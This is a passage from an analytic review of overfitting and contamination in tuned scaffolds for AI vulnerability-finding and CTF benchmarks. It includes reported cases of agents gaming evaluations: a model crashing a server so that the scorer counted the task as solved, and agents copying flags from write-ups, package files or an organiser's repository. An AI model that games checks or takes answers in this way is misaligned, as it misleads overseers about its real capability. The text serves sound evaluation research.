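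Richer feedback is a plausible cause of overfitting, and Allouah and Duchi's results suggest it should do harm. An automatic search reads logs of individual failures, while a Kaggle contestant gets one number. But ImageNet researchers mostly worked on a set whose correct labels they had, so they could have studied every error, and their progress still carried over to new images. Detailed feedback alone evidently isn't enough to cause serious overfitting. How people use it may matter more, but none of these studies varied only the feedback.

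A scaffold can also store answers as text. The settings an image researcher adjusts mostly can't; changing a classifier's learning rate, for example, doesn't let anyone write in the label of a particular test photo. Recht and colleagues suggest that this narrow range of possible classifiers may have protected the image benchmarks. In the Terminal-Bench experiments that revised the scaffold separately for each task, agents wrote down exact software versions, file paths and facts about a dataset. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* concludes that most of these edits stored memorised fixes rather than general strategies.

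Storage can't be the whole explanation either. Meta-Harness had the same freedom to write code on all four of Ding and colleagues' benchmarks, but the audit found many shortcuts on LiveMath and ALFWorld and hardly any on SWE-bench. The first two have regularities that a few lines of text can exploit across many tasks, whereas each SWE-bench bug needs its own patch. Limiting what the search may edit helped on only one of those two benchmarks. With the same small model, overfitting made up 44% of the ALFWorld gain for SkillOpt, which revises only a document of written advice, and 93% for Meta-Harness. On LiveMath, it made up 88% of the gain for SkillOpt and 78% for Meta-Harness.

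The stored text can come from the tuning model's training data as well as from the benchmark's logs. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the ALFWorld scaffolds for much smaller models, and Ding and colleagues suspect that its training data included the benchmark. Running the seed scaffold would not expose this contamination, because the small model has not memorized the answers and scores low until the tuned scaffold supplies them. A strong model that tunes a CTF scaffold could also pass on what it memorized from published write-ups.

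### Where vulnerability-finding tasks fall

Vulnerability-finding tasks are least like LiveMath, because a fixed answer can't pass a benchmark in which every task has its own flag or needs its own crashing input. CyberGym is also much larger than the benchmarks in the scaffold experiments, but many of its tasks are related, and it is still smaller than the test set of a typical large Kaggle contest.

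In other respects, vulnerability-finding benchmarks are more like automatic scaffold search than image recognition. Developers read full logs and can write anything they learn into a prompt. Cybench's 40 tasks are too few to distinguish small improvements from luck. CTF organisers reuse types of puzzle, and OSS-Fuzz projects reuse file formats, so a stored hint can help with several tasks.

Among Ding and colleagues' benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified is the closest to vulnerability finding, because its agents also work in real code and a program checks the result. If security scaffolds behave the same way, auditors should find few hard-coded answers in them, but some gains will still vanish on new tasks, as they did in two of the five SWE-bench cases. depthfirst's agent, whose score held up on new CyberGym tasks, resembles the more successful cases. However, none of the experiments in this section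 tuned a security agent, and bug fixing differs from bug finding. A developer can often guess what a good patch looks like from other patches, but an input that crashes one program is usually little help in crashing another.

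## Experiments that tuned security scaffolds on one set and tested them on another

A few researchers have tested both a seed scaffold and a revised one on security tasks not used in the revision. The revised scaffolds mostly did better, but the size of the improvement is less certain because some of the test sets are small and some of the reported scaffolds are the best of several.

### Rewriting a CTF workflow

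Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how far an attacker with a small budget could improve a hacking agent without outside help. They dropped ten faulty InterCode-CTF tasks and split the other 90 into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks. To make the two sets about equally hard, they ran the seed scaffold ten times on all 90 tasks, sorted the tasks into five groups by success rate and drew tasks for both sets from each group. They used the test-task results from these runs only to balance the sets.

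The seed scaffold was the standard NYU CTF Bench agent without its option to give up. It ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model, which also did the rewriting:

1. The model received the code of every earlier workflow, along with each one's success rate on the development tasks.
2. It rewrote the function that controls one turn of the agent's work, for example by calling the model several times and keeping one answer.
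3. Wei and colleagues ran the new workflow on the development tasks and added its code and score to the archive.

The model received one number per workflow and no logs, much less than a human developer sees. So little feedback should limit overfitting, but it also makes the search erratic. Wei and colleagues report a general upward trend with large swings from one workflow to the next.

On the 36 test tasks, the seed scaffold failed 16.2 on average. The workflow from round 2 failed 13.2 and the one from round 9 failed 13.4, so both gained about 8 percentage points. The seven rounds after round 2 brought no apparent improvement. The size of the gain depends on which runs of the seed scaffold serve as the baseline. Elsewhere, Wei and colleagues use a baseline success rate of 58%, or 15.1 failures, which would reduce the gain to about 5 points.

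Much of the gain came from eliminating output that the scaffold couldn't parse, which caused the model to fail an average of 2.9 tasks with the seed scaffold and none with the rewritten workflows. Wrong flags and endless repetition of one command also became rarer, while running out of turns became more common. Fixing unreadable output should help this model on any task, but it may not help a model that already gets the format right.

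Wei and colleagues don't say whether they used development or test scores to choose the workflow behind their main result on the test set. They plot "the best average pass@1" among the workflows found so far, with five runs of each. Their cost estimate includes testing one "final selected workflow", which suggests that they used development scores.

If they chose the workflow by its test score instead, luck could account for much of the gain. Suppose scores on repeated attempts at a typical task have a variance of 0.1. The average of five runs on 36 tasks then has a standard error of √(0.1 / 180), or 2.4 points, and the highest-scoring of ten equally good workflows would score about 3.6 points too high.

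The small test set makes the results imprecise under either procedure. At a success rate of 58%, one run on 36 tasks has a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 36), or 8.2 points, so a 95% interval extends about 16 points either way. Averaging five runs would reduce this only to perhaps 13 points, because every run uses the same tasks. Wei and colleagues plot narrower intervals because they resample the attempts at each task and keep the tasks fixed.

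The gain is less uncertain than either score because both scaffolds were tested on the same tasks. But if the change in success rate has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the average change has a standard error of 5 points. A gain of 5 to 8 points on these tasks is then compatible with no gain on new tasks.

Wei and colleagues also used the split to fine-tune the model on 33 of its own successful development runs. They report that the version trained for five passes over this data consistently beat the original on the test tasks. But they count 16.8 failures for that version and 16.2 for the original. With 36 tasks, even the direction of a small effect can depend on which runs are counted.

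### Telling vulnerable functions from patched ones

*MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger test set and a narrower task. Its detector reads one C or C++ function and decides whether it is vulnerable. The data pairs every vulnerable function with the same function after its developers fixed it, and the detector judges each one separately.

The main measure is pairwise accuracy. With *N* pairs, it is

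(number of pairs where the detector flags the vulnerable function and clears the patched one) / *N*

A detector that flags everything gets half of its individual decisions right and finds every vulnerability, but its pairwise accuracy is 0. One that flips a fair coin for each function scores 25% on average. The measure is strict because the two functions in a pair may differ by only a line or two, so a detector that flags any risky-looking code will flag both and get the pair wrong.

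The search used 150 pairs from TitanVul, a collection of public vulnerabilities, and 52 from CWEval, a set of programming tasks with secure and insecure solutions. The seed scaffold was a 151-line program that prepares a prompt for step-by-step analysis and reads the verdict. In each round, an optimizing agent studied all earlier scaffolds, their scores and their labelled predictions, then wrote a new version. The 202 pairs are a development set in the sense used here, because the optimizer learned from the individual answers, although Ceka and colleagues call them a validation set.

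The team tested on 430 pairs from 141 projects in another collection, PrimeVul, and never gave them to the optimizer. This count excludes five pairs that the team removed because they also appeared in the search set. Both sets may still contain bugs from the same projects.

After each search, Ceka and colleagues kept a frontier of scaffolds, chosen by pairwise accuracy and by how often the detector named the right type of weakness and at least one right line. A scaffold stayed on the frontier unless another did at least as well on both measures and better on one. The gains in pairwise accuracy over the seed scaffold were:

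| Model | Gain on 202 search pairs | Gain on 430 PrimeVul pairs | Scaffolds on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 21.3 points | 11.9 points | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.8 points | 25.8 points | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.3 points | 8.4 points | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.4 points | 5.6 points | 1 |

The average gain fell from 19.5 points on the search pairs to 12.9 on PrimeVul. Excluding DeepSeek V4 Flash from the average, less than half of the gain carried over. The difference between the two gains was largest for Opus 4.6, at 14.9 points, even though its search was the shortest, at four rounds. Some of these differences probably reflect adaptive overfitting, but the two sets come from different sources, and the same improvement may raise scores more on one than on the other.

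This is a tougher test than a random split of one dataset because it would also expose tuning to quirks in how TitanVul's functions were chosen and labelled. It could still miss tuning to the format, since both sets consist of isolated functions in matched pairs.

### The best of five scaffolds

The 25.8-point figure is probably a little too high. Ceka and colleagues chose the frontier scaffolds using only search results, but for each evaluation they report "the best harness from the validation frontier". For DeepSeek V4 Flash, that apparently means whichever of the five scaffolds did best on PrimeVul.

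Chance alone can't have added much to the gain. The paper describes it as a 2.9-fold increase, which implies a rise from about 14% to 39%. At 39%, the standard error on 430 pairs is 2.4 points, and the top score among five equally good scaffolds would be less than 3 points too high on average. If the five differ in quality, the problem is bigger, because a developer without PrimeVul's answers wouldn't know which one to use. The GLM-5.3 result avoids this problem because its frontier had only one scaffold.

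Ceka and colleagues also ran several scaffolds from the DeepSeek search, unchanged, on GPT-4o, an older model. The seed scaffold got 71 of the 430 pairs right, and the transferred ones got between 79 and 101, a gain of about 2 to 7 percentage points depending on which was chosen. To compare their method with other published detectors, they used the transferred scaffold with the highest accuracy on individual functions, which got 100 pairs right.

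Four models that took no part in the search gained between 4.7 and 14.7 points. Claude Opus 5 gained the most, using a scaffold tuned with Opus 4.6, which itself gained 8.4 points. So the tuned scaffolds can also help models that weren't used to tune them. But these evaluations reuse the same 430 pairs, so they don't test whether the scaffolds would work on other functions.

### Fewer alarms or better judgment

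The tuned scaffolds on the frontiers flagged 31% to 49% fewer functions than the seed scaffolds and produced 33% to 60% fewer false positives, but they generally missed more vulnerabilities.

A scaffold can raise pairwise accuracy just by flagging fewer functions. A detector that flags 80% of functions at random gets 16% of pairs right (0.8 × 0.2), and one that flags 50% at random gets 25%. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached about 39% with its tuned scaffold, so it must also have become better at telling the functions in a pair apart.

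For GPT-4o the picture is more mixed. The published figures make it possible to count reversed pairs, where the detector clears the vulnerable function and flags the patched one. Pairs in which it flags both functions add equally to true and false positives, so

correct pairs − reversed pairs = true positives − false positives

On 435 pairs (including the five overlapping ones), the seed scaffold produced 252 true positives, 234 false positives and 74 correct pairs, which implies that it labelled 56 pairs exactly backwards. The tuned scaffold produced 186 true positives, 144 false positives and 103 correct pairs (29 more), which implies 61 backwards pairs (five more). Its 103 correct pairs exceed the best competing detector's 81 but are slightly below the 109 expected from coin-flipping.

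Ceka and colleagues also checked for cheating by having another language model search every scaffold for stored examples, labels and hints about the dataset. It found none in the frontier scaffolds, so they are unlikely to work by looking up stored answers. However, reading the text alone would probably not reveal advice that sounds general but happens to suit these datasets.

### What single functions leave out

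The detector in these experiments is hardly an agent. It has no tools, so it can't open other files or run the program, and it keeps no information from one function to the next. MetaVul therefore can't test most of what developers tune in a vulnerability-finding scaffold, such as turn limits, memory, the division of work among subagents or the choice of which code to examine.

Some vulnerabilities also can't be judged from one function. For example, a missing length check may be dangerous only if some caller hasn't already checked the length. An agent with the whole program could check the callers and then try to trigger the flaw. MetaVul doesn't require a detector to support its verdict by triggering the flaw.

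A scaffold can improve pairwise accuracy substantially and still be useless for scanning a codebase, because half of the functions in the test are vulnerable and far fewer are in a real program. If GPT-4o in its tuned scaffold kept the same rates on a codebase of 10,000 functions, ten of them vulnerable, it would flag about four of the ten and roughly 3,300 functions that are not vulnerable.

### Prompts and program context on unpublished bugs

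Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, did give their agents a codebase, a TypeScript gateway that passes requests to language-model providers. They call it Conduit to hide its identity. The code is public, but its vulnerabilities were not yet public when the agents scanned it.

The researchers compared fixed versions of an existing scaffold instead of running a search. The scaffold, DeepSec, is open source. It picks out suspicious files and has an agent investigate them. One version used a minimal prompt of a few sentences. Another used DeepSec's own engineered prompt, with severity definitions, a list of vulnerability types and advice on avoiding false alarms. Six more added program context to the engineered prompt. The main one of the six used CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, to list which functions call each other and where outside input enters.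 Each of four models ran twice with each version.

A report counted only if it passed the model's own recheck and a source review by another model, and a working demonstration confirmed it. Galea Curmi and Wilde then weighted each confirmed vulnerability by severity, from 2 for low to 5 for critical. The weighted total for Gemma-4-31B, a small open model, was 86% higher with the engineered prompt with CodeQL context than with the minimal prompt. The increase was 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer-2.5 and 2% for GPT-5.5, the frontier model in the comparison.

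This looks like a smooth decline with model strength, but it measures two changes at once. The unweighted counts separate them:

| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and CodeQL context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |

The engineered prompt alone helped every model, with gains of 62% for Gemma, 134% for GLM-5.1, 26% for Composer-2.5 and 8% for GPT-5.5. The frontier model still gained least, but the gains no longer declined smoothly from model to model. Adding context to the prompt helped only Gemma, and GLM-5.1 found 29.5 fewer vulnerabilities with it.

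Even this comparison is imperfect, because the results for the engineered prompt come from a separate experiment with 24 configurations, and some of its runs cost much more. GLM-5.1 cost $71 per run with the engineered prompt, compared with $13 with the minimal prompt and $24 with context. Composer-2.5 cost $20 with the engineered prompt, about $6 with the minimal prompt and about $5 with context. Some of the engineered prompt's apparent advantage may therefore come from longer investigations, although GPT-5.5 cost close to $100 in all three cases.

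There were also only two runs, and the effect of the CodeQL context varied widely between them. GLM-5.1 found 29 vulnerabilities with the context and 36 with the minimal prompt in the first run, but 55 and 25 in the second. With the context, GPT-5.5 found ten fewer vulnerabilities in the first run and ten more in the second. Only Gemma and Composer-2.5 found more with the context in both runs.

Galea Curmi and Wilde avoided one way of inflating their results by choosing the CodeQL version as their main comparison in advance. If they had reported the best of the six context versions for each model, GPT-5.5 would have shown a 14% gain in confirmed vulnerabilities instead of none.

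### Twenty-one files from CyberGym

To check whether the benefit carries over to other software, Galea Curmi and Wilde ran the scaffold on 21 C and C++ files from CyberGym. They used level 0, which gives the agent no description of the bug, but made the task easier by telling the agent which file contained the vulnerability. They counted a task as solved if the agent identified the known vulnerability, even without producing a crashing input.

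With the CodeQL context, all four models gained one or two tasks: Composer-2.5 rose from 17 to 19, GPT-5.5 from 14 to 15, GLM-5.1 from 8 to 10, and Gemma from 4 to 5. If each model were equally likely to gain or lose, all four would gain by chance one time in 16. The chance is higher if the models respond alike to the same 21 files.

Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude that the effect on CyberGym has the same direction as on Conduit, but whether it does depends on the CyberGym baseline. They call that baseline the "base harness", their name elsewhere for the version with the engineered prompt. If it means the same here, the direction differs for three of the four models, because on Conduit the context made those models perform worse than the engineered prompt alone.

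The engineered prompt may fit Conduit, a web service that calls language models, better than a C library that parses images. It describes the model as an expert in web application security, and its list of vulnerability types includes web endpoints that call paid language-model services without protection against abuse. Most of the list is irrelevant to the C library, so program context may help more there. Such a fit would be to a type of target, and tests on more web services wouldn't reveal it.

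### Adapting to one target

The scaffolds described so far stayed fixed during testing. Some agents instead revise themselves while they work on a target, which changes what counts as overfitting. A hint that helps with only one task is a defect in a scaffold meant for all tasks, but it is useful to an agent that only has to solve that task.

Wei and colleagues tested a simple form of such adaptation on their 36 test tasks. After a failed attempt, the model reads the log and writes down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The scaffold adds this advice to the task description, and the agent starts the same task again. The process ends when the agent finds the flag or runs out of attempts. The fair comparison is with the same number of attempts by the unchanged scaffold. The average number of tasks still unsolved was:

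| Attempts | Unchanged scaffold | Revised advice after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

After ten attempts, runs with the advice are ahead of runs without it by a third of a task. The advice may help slightly more than that, because its runs were a task behind after the first attempt, which comes before any advice. Still, most of the improvement comes from retrying. Wei and colleagues' main result is an improvement of more than 40% over the baseline for under $36 of computing. Their baseline is a single attempt, which scores 58%, and ten unchanged attempts reach 81%, which is already 39% better.

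Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, found a much larger advantage with a more elaborate method. Their system revises four parts of the scaffold: the general strategy, the rules for using the command line, the processing of program output, and a library of specialised techniques. For each target it proceeds as follows:

1. The seed agent attempts the target, and a check determines whether it succeeded.
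2. If it failed, a model summarises the log, lists possible reasons for the failure and scores the progress.
3. The model writes three new versions of the scaffold, which attempt the target in turn.
4. The versions that made the most progress become the parents of the next generation.

The process stops at the first success or after at most 16 attempts. Fan and colleagues compared it with 16 independent attempts by the seed agent, using four open models. One benchmark, CVEBench, has 40 real vulnerabilities in web applications and can give the agent a description of the flaw or withhold it. The average success rates across models, calculated from the published results, are:

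| Benchmark | Seed agent, 1 attempt | Seed agent, 16 attempts | CyberEvolver, up to 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench | 19% | 26% | 38% |
| AutoPenBench (33 penetration tests) | 32% | 45% | 66% |
| CVEBench without description | 15% | 17% | 31% |
| CVEBench with description | 19% | 31% | 38% |

CyberEvolver was ahead in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 13.6 points. It used 17.5% fewer tokens than the 16 independent attempts, so extra computing can't explain the lead. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, retries with a fixed scaffold had done about as well as automatic search.

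The seed agents leave more room for improvement than Wei and colleagues' agent did. Increasing the number of attempts from four to 16 raised the seed agents' success rates by only 1.4 points on average, which suggests that they kept making the same mistakes. Wei and colleagues' unchanged agent gained about 7 points between its fourth and tenth attempts. Adaptation may help most when a fixed scaffold keeps repeating its mistakes, though the two studies also differ in models and tasks.

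One extreme result, Qwen3-235B's rise from 24% to 64% on AutoPenBench, contributes a lot to the average lead, which would be 11.8 points without it. Each AutoPenBench task is worth 3 points and each CVEBench task 2.5, so several of the smaller leads amount to two or three tasks.

### Shared advice and private advice

Fan and colleagues also compared tuning across tasks with adapting to one target. They used ACE, a method from outside security that collects lessons from experience in a written playbook. One version used a single playbook for all targets on a benchmark, and the other used a separate playbook for each target.

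The shared playbook didn't help on average. Fan and colleagues compared ACE's results from four attempts per target with the seed agent's results from 16, which makes ACE look worse than it was. With four attempts each, ACE still scored 1.9 points below the seed agent on average and did worse in nine of the 16 combinations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the variety of security tasks, since a technique that works on one target may waste time on the next.

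Separate playbooks did better. With Kimi-K2.5, success rose from 34.4% to 43.2% on NYU CTF Bench and from 45.5% to 54.5% on AutoPenBench. However, those runs had 16 attempts instead of four. With 16 attempts, the seed agent solved 39.6% of NYU CTF Bench and 60.6% of AutoPenBench, so the separate playbooks beat plain retries only on NYU CTF Bench.

The scaffolds CyberEvolver produces may be as specialised as these playbooks. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether a scaffold evolved on one target helps with another, so their results support the adaptation method but not the reuse of its scaffolds on other targets.

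### Feedback that a real target would give

If an agent adapts its scaffold to each target but always starts from the same seed scaffold and keeps nothing for the next target, the adaptation is part of the system being tested. The test set remains held out, because each benchmark task is as new to the agent as a real target would be. If the agent carries lessons from one test task to another, for example in a shared playbook, it is tuning on the test set during evaluation.

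The developer can also overfit the adaptation method itself. Choosing the number of generations or rewriting the diagnosis prompt after seeing test scores is tuning across tasks, even if the agent keeps no memory between targets.

The feedback an agent uses matters as much as its memory. In a CTF competition, contestants learn immediately whether a flag is correct, so an agent may use that signal too. An agent searching for memory errors can run the program and see whether it crashes. It can't check whether its input would also crash the patched version, because no patch exists yet. Tencent had to remove this kind of feedback from its CyberGym run. Labels like those MetaVul's optimizer received are useful for tuning beforehand, but nobody has them for the function under investigation.

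CyberEvolver's diagnosis step uses the challenge's metadata as well as the log. On NYU CTF Bench, the challenge file contains the flag, so anyone who repeats this design must remove the flag first to avoid accidentally leaking it.

Fresh starts also help the agent. Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets that an agent can copy or reset, such as a program file, and those that earlier attempts can change, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures. They allow ten or more attempts at a program file but only one at such a login page. CyberEvolver's benchmarks include running services, and an attacker wouldn't normally get 16 fresh starts against a real service. The comparison with 16 seed attempts is still fair, because both sides get the same resets. But the 66% on AutoPenBench isn't an estimate of how often the agent would succeed against a system it can attack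 only once.

Every benchmark task also has something to find. CyberEvolver treats each unsuccessful attempt as a failure and tries to diagnose it. In a program that may have no vulnerability, finding nothing could just as well be the correct result, and the agent would keep rewriting a scaffold that had nothing wrong with it.

With no flag and often no crash to confirm a finding, the agents in Conduit could only check their own reports. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's larger comparison, between 5.5% and 34.5% of the security reports that passed this check were false or unproven, depending on the configuration. An audit of 12 of the 24 configurations showed that the models had also rejected about a tenth of the real flaws they found. An agent that revised its scaffold based on such verdicts would sometimes learn from false alarms and sometimes abandon an approach that had worked.

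## Scores on fresh targets: live competitions, new vulnerabilities and unpublished bugs

The bugs in Conduit were still unpublished when Galea Curmi and Wilde's agents scanned the code, so no model could have memorised them, no agent could have looked them up, and no developer could have tuned a scaffold on them. A fresh target has all three advantages only if its bugs became public late enough. The model can't have memorised a bug that became public after the model's training data ends, but the developer may still have tuned the scaffold on that bug if it became public before she froze the scaffold.

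A fresh target can be harder than the old ones, in which case a low score is weak evidence of tuning. A fresh target in the same format as the old tasks also won't show whether an agent has been fitted to that format. Agents can also get credit without doing the task. In November 2025, CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, described a case from its private version of *CVE-Bench* (2025), the set of 40 web vulnerabilities that Fan and colleagues used. GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scoring program counted the task as solved. A new vulnerability with the same scoring program would have the same loophole.

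The name of CVE-Bench's "zero-day setting" can mislead, because "zero-day" normally refers to flaws nobody has reported. In this setting the agent gets no description of the flaw, but all 40 flaws were already in the National Vulnerability Database.

### Five live competitions

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested agents in five live capture-the-flag competitions in July and August 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WwCTF, SekaiCTF and ScriptCTF.

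Entering many agents in a real contest under separate accounts would clutter the public ranking, but on a shared account, a challenge that one agent had solved would show up as solved for all of them. CTFusion puts a program between the agents and the contest website. The program keeps a separate record for each agent and forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge. When another agent later submits a flag for that challenge, it checks the flag locally.

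Lee and colleagues combined three models with two existing CTF scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each combination had up to three attempts per challenge, at about $3 each. They ran the same combinations under the same limits on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, leaving out four tasks that they had used while building CTFusion. The published percentages imply 176 live challenges and these numbers of solved tasks:

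| Model | Scaffold | NYU CTF Bench, of 180 | Live contests, of 176 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 35 (19.4%) | 17 (9.7%) |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 26 (14.4%) | 9 (5.1%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 22 (12.2%) | 9 (5.1%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 19 (10.6%) | 9 (5.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 31 (17.2%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 23 (12.8%) | 10 (5.7%) |

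The average score is 14.4% on the old tasks and 6.3% on the live ones. Chance alone probably didn't produce this 8-point gap. Its standard error would be about 3 points even if all six combinations had solved exactly the same tasks, in which case six runs would be no more informative than one.

Results within a single contest are much noisier. On CubeCTF's 16 challenges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well enough with D-CIPHER to place 90th among 1,059 teams, but it didn't place with EnIGMA. In SekaiCTF, only one of the six combinations earned a rank.

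### Four possible causes of the gap

The live challenges may have been harder. The models may have memorised solutions to the old tasks, which date from 2017 to 2023 and often have public write-ups. Agents may have looked up solutions during the runs. Or developers may have tuned their scaffolds to NYU CTF Bench.

Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using the weights that the website CTFtime gives to competitions, based on participation, placements and community votes. The average weight is 39.6 for the five live contests and 31.6 for the contests that NYU CTF Bench draws on. They conclude that the two sets are broadly comparable, with the live one somewhat harder. But each weight applies to a whole event, and popular events can have easy challenges.

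Their logs suggest how much difficulty could matter. NYU CTF Bench includes both qualifying and final rounds of the same competition. Across all combinations, agents succeeded in 116 of 1,791 attempts at qualifying tasks (6.5%) and 42 of 1,233 attempts at finals tasks (3.4%). Finals tasks may have fewer public write-ups, but the obvious reason for the drop is that they are harder. An ordinary difference in difficulty can therefore roughly halve a success rate, which would account for most of the drop from the old tasks to the live ones.

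To test for contamination, Lee and colleagues reran D-CIPHER on NYU CTF Bench with two of the models and a "no-cheat" prompt, which told them not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". GPT-4.1 went from 26 solved tasks to 17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 23 to 18, so the total fell from 49 of 360 to 35. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that much of D-CIPHER's success came from recalled solutions.

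I don't think the test supports that conclusion. Everything a language model knows about security is pre-trained knowledge, so a model that took the instruction literally would get worse at any CTF task, memorised or not. Running the same prompt on live challenges would have shown whether this happens, but Lee and colleagues don't report doing so. Even taken at face value, the 3.9-point drop that the prompt caused in the two models' average accounts for less than half of the gap. With D-CIPHER, their average was 8.2 points lower on live challenges than on NYU CTF Bench.

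### When agents look up the answer

Lee and colleagues also built a version of D-CIPHER with a web search tool. Its success rate on NYU CTF Bench was 24.1%, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary version. In the logs, the agent looked up solutions in 71 cases, copying the flag from an outside source in 63 and following a published write-up in eight. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which comes with the flags, and printed the one it needed.

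These lookups probably explain the whole improvement. The search version solved about 130 of 540 combinations of model and task, and the ordinary version solved 68. If each of the 71 lookups accounts for a different solve, subtracting them leaves about 59, fewer than the ordinary version solved, though some of those tasks would have been solvable anyway. But the prompts for the search version required every plan to start with a web search, and the example plan suggested researching "techniques and solutions", so the 71 cases show how exposed the benchmark is but don't measure how often an agent would choose to look up solutions.

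They also can't explain the 14.4%, because that figure comes from the ordinary agents, which had no search tool. But an agent can find write-ups without one. CAISI searched its old Cybench logs and found agents using ordinary commands to download them. GPT-5 had solved challenges this way three times and o3 once, while no other model CAISI checked had succeeded. Three tasks would be worth 7.5 points on Cybench if GPT-5 had attempted each task once. They would be worth less if it had more runs, and the number of runs varied across CAISI's models. CAISI checked the cases by hand but warns that its search may have missed some.

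Cutting the internet connection doesn't remove every leak. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution string in a task's configuration file.

### What the logs say about recovered flags

If logs can reveal lookups, they might also show how much of a benchmark score comes from real attacks. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a tool called CTF-Abacus to measure this in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* It lists an agent's actions in order, then locates the first one that exploits the target and the point where the flag first appears. The tool counts the solve as genuine if the flag came from the target after the exploit. Otherwise it records another origin, such as a website, the agent's own reasoning, or a file the agent could read without attacking anything.

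Two language models judge each run separately. When security researchers rechecked 92 runs without seeing the verdicts, they agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that the tool had found no exploit.

Milner and colleagues applied this to 1,435 attempts by six recent models, all using D-CIPHER, on 240 challenges from InterCode-CTF, Cybench, CTFTiny and a set from Hack The Box. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The logs showed a working attack behind 72.9% of them, with a range of 62% to 87% across benchmarks. In another 10.9%, the agent had validly worked out the flag in its reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither a working attack nor valid reasoning behind them, and on Cybench that share was 31%.

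The task itself exposed most of the unsupported flags (151). The agent recalled or looked up only 17, which is 1.6% of all recovered flags. That low share is weaker evidence against a large contamination effect than it appears, because the 17 cases are a minimum. The method can only catch a model that recalls the flag itself. A model that has read a write-up can carry out the intended attack from memory, and its log will look like a genuine solve.

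Faulty set-ups can also encourage agents to look up solutions. In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the server it was supposed to attack, so it read the solution in the organisers' public repository.

A developer can overfit to exposed flags. She might notice in her logs that searching every file for the flag's usual prefix sometimes works, and add this search to the prompt as a first step. The score would rise, possibly even on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, but the agent would be no better at attacking anything. Requiring evidence of an attack lowered the six models' scores by about 17 to 23 points and changed their order, so the choice of scoring rule can affect which version of an agent looks best.

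### The four-cell comparison

None of these checks isolates tuning. EnIGMA and D-CIPHER come from teams that overlap with the makers of NYU CTF Bench, so tuning on its tasks is a possible cause of the gap, although the separate development challenges may have prevented it. To measure the effect of tuning, a researcher needs the seed scaffold as well as the tuned one, and has to run both on old and fresh tasks. Subtracting the seed scaffold's drop between old and fresh tasks from the tuned scaffold's drop gives the same result as the earlier formula for adaptive overfitting. Here is an invented example:

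| Scaffold | Old tasks | Fresh tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Seed | 40% | 35% | 5 points |

Nobody tuned the seed scaffold, so its 5-point loss must come from harder tasks or contamination. The tuned scaffold loses 10 points more than the seed scaffold, and that difference is the estimate of overfitting.

The estimate is correct only if difficulty and contamination lower both scaffolds' scores by the same number of points, and they may well not. If the fresh tasks are hard enough to halve every success rate, a scaffold that solves 60% of the old tasks drops by 30 points and one that solves 40% drops by 20. The formula then gives 10 points of overfitting, even if the better scaffold's developer had never seen the benchmark. Comparing ratios as well is one way to check. In the invented example, the seed scaffold keeps 87.5% of its score on fresh tasks.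 If the tuned one did too, it would score 52.5%, so by this measure the overfitting is 7.5 points instead of 10.

The CTFusion results show why this matters in practice. EnIGMA fell from 16.3% to 7.2% and D-CIPHER from 12.6% to 5.3%. In points, EnIGMA lost more, 9.1 compared with 7.3. In proportion, EnIGMA kept 44% of its score and D-CIPHER 42%, which is practically the same. (Neither scaffold is the seed of the other, so this comparison couldn't isolate tuning anyway.)

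Contamination can also affect the two scaffolds differently. A tuned scaffold with a higher turn limit gives the model more chances to remember and submit an old flag. If a strong model wrote the tuned scaffold, it may have put memorised solutions into the prompt. Both effects would count as overfitting in the formula, and tuning did cause them in a way, but they need a different remedy.

The comparison also needs many tasks, because it combines the errors of four scores. Suppose the researcher has 180 old tasks and 180 fresh ones, about the number of live challenges that five contests supplied, and runs each scaffold once per task. If a quarter of the tasks change outcome between the scaffolds, the standard error of the estimate is about 5 points. An estimate of 10 points would then have a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 20.

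None of the security studies discussed here has used all four cells to isolate tuning. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its scaffold, CTFAgent, builds on the environment that comes with NYU CTF Bench, adding better tools, live connections to remote programs, hints about common mistakes, and a searchable library of techniques taken from more than a thousand write-ups. CTFAgent solved 18 of the 200 NYU CTF Bench tasks, compared with 8 in the published results for the benchmark's own scaffold. On the 46 challenges of picoCTF 2024, CTFAgent solved 19, which would have put it in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 teams, and the benchmark's scaffold solved 12, which would have put it in the top 47.2%.

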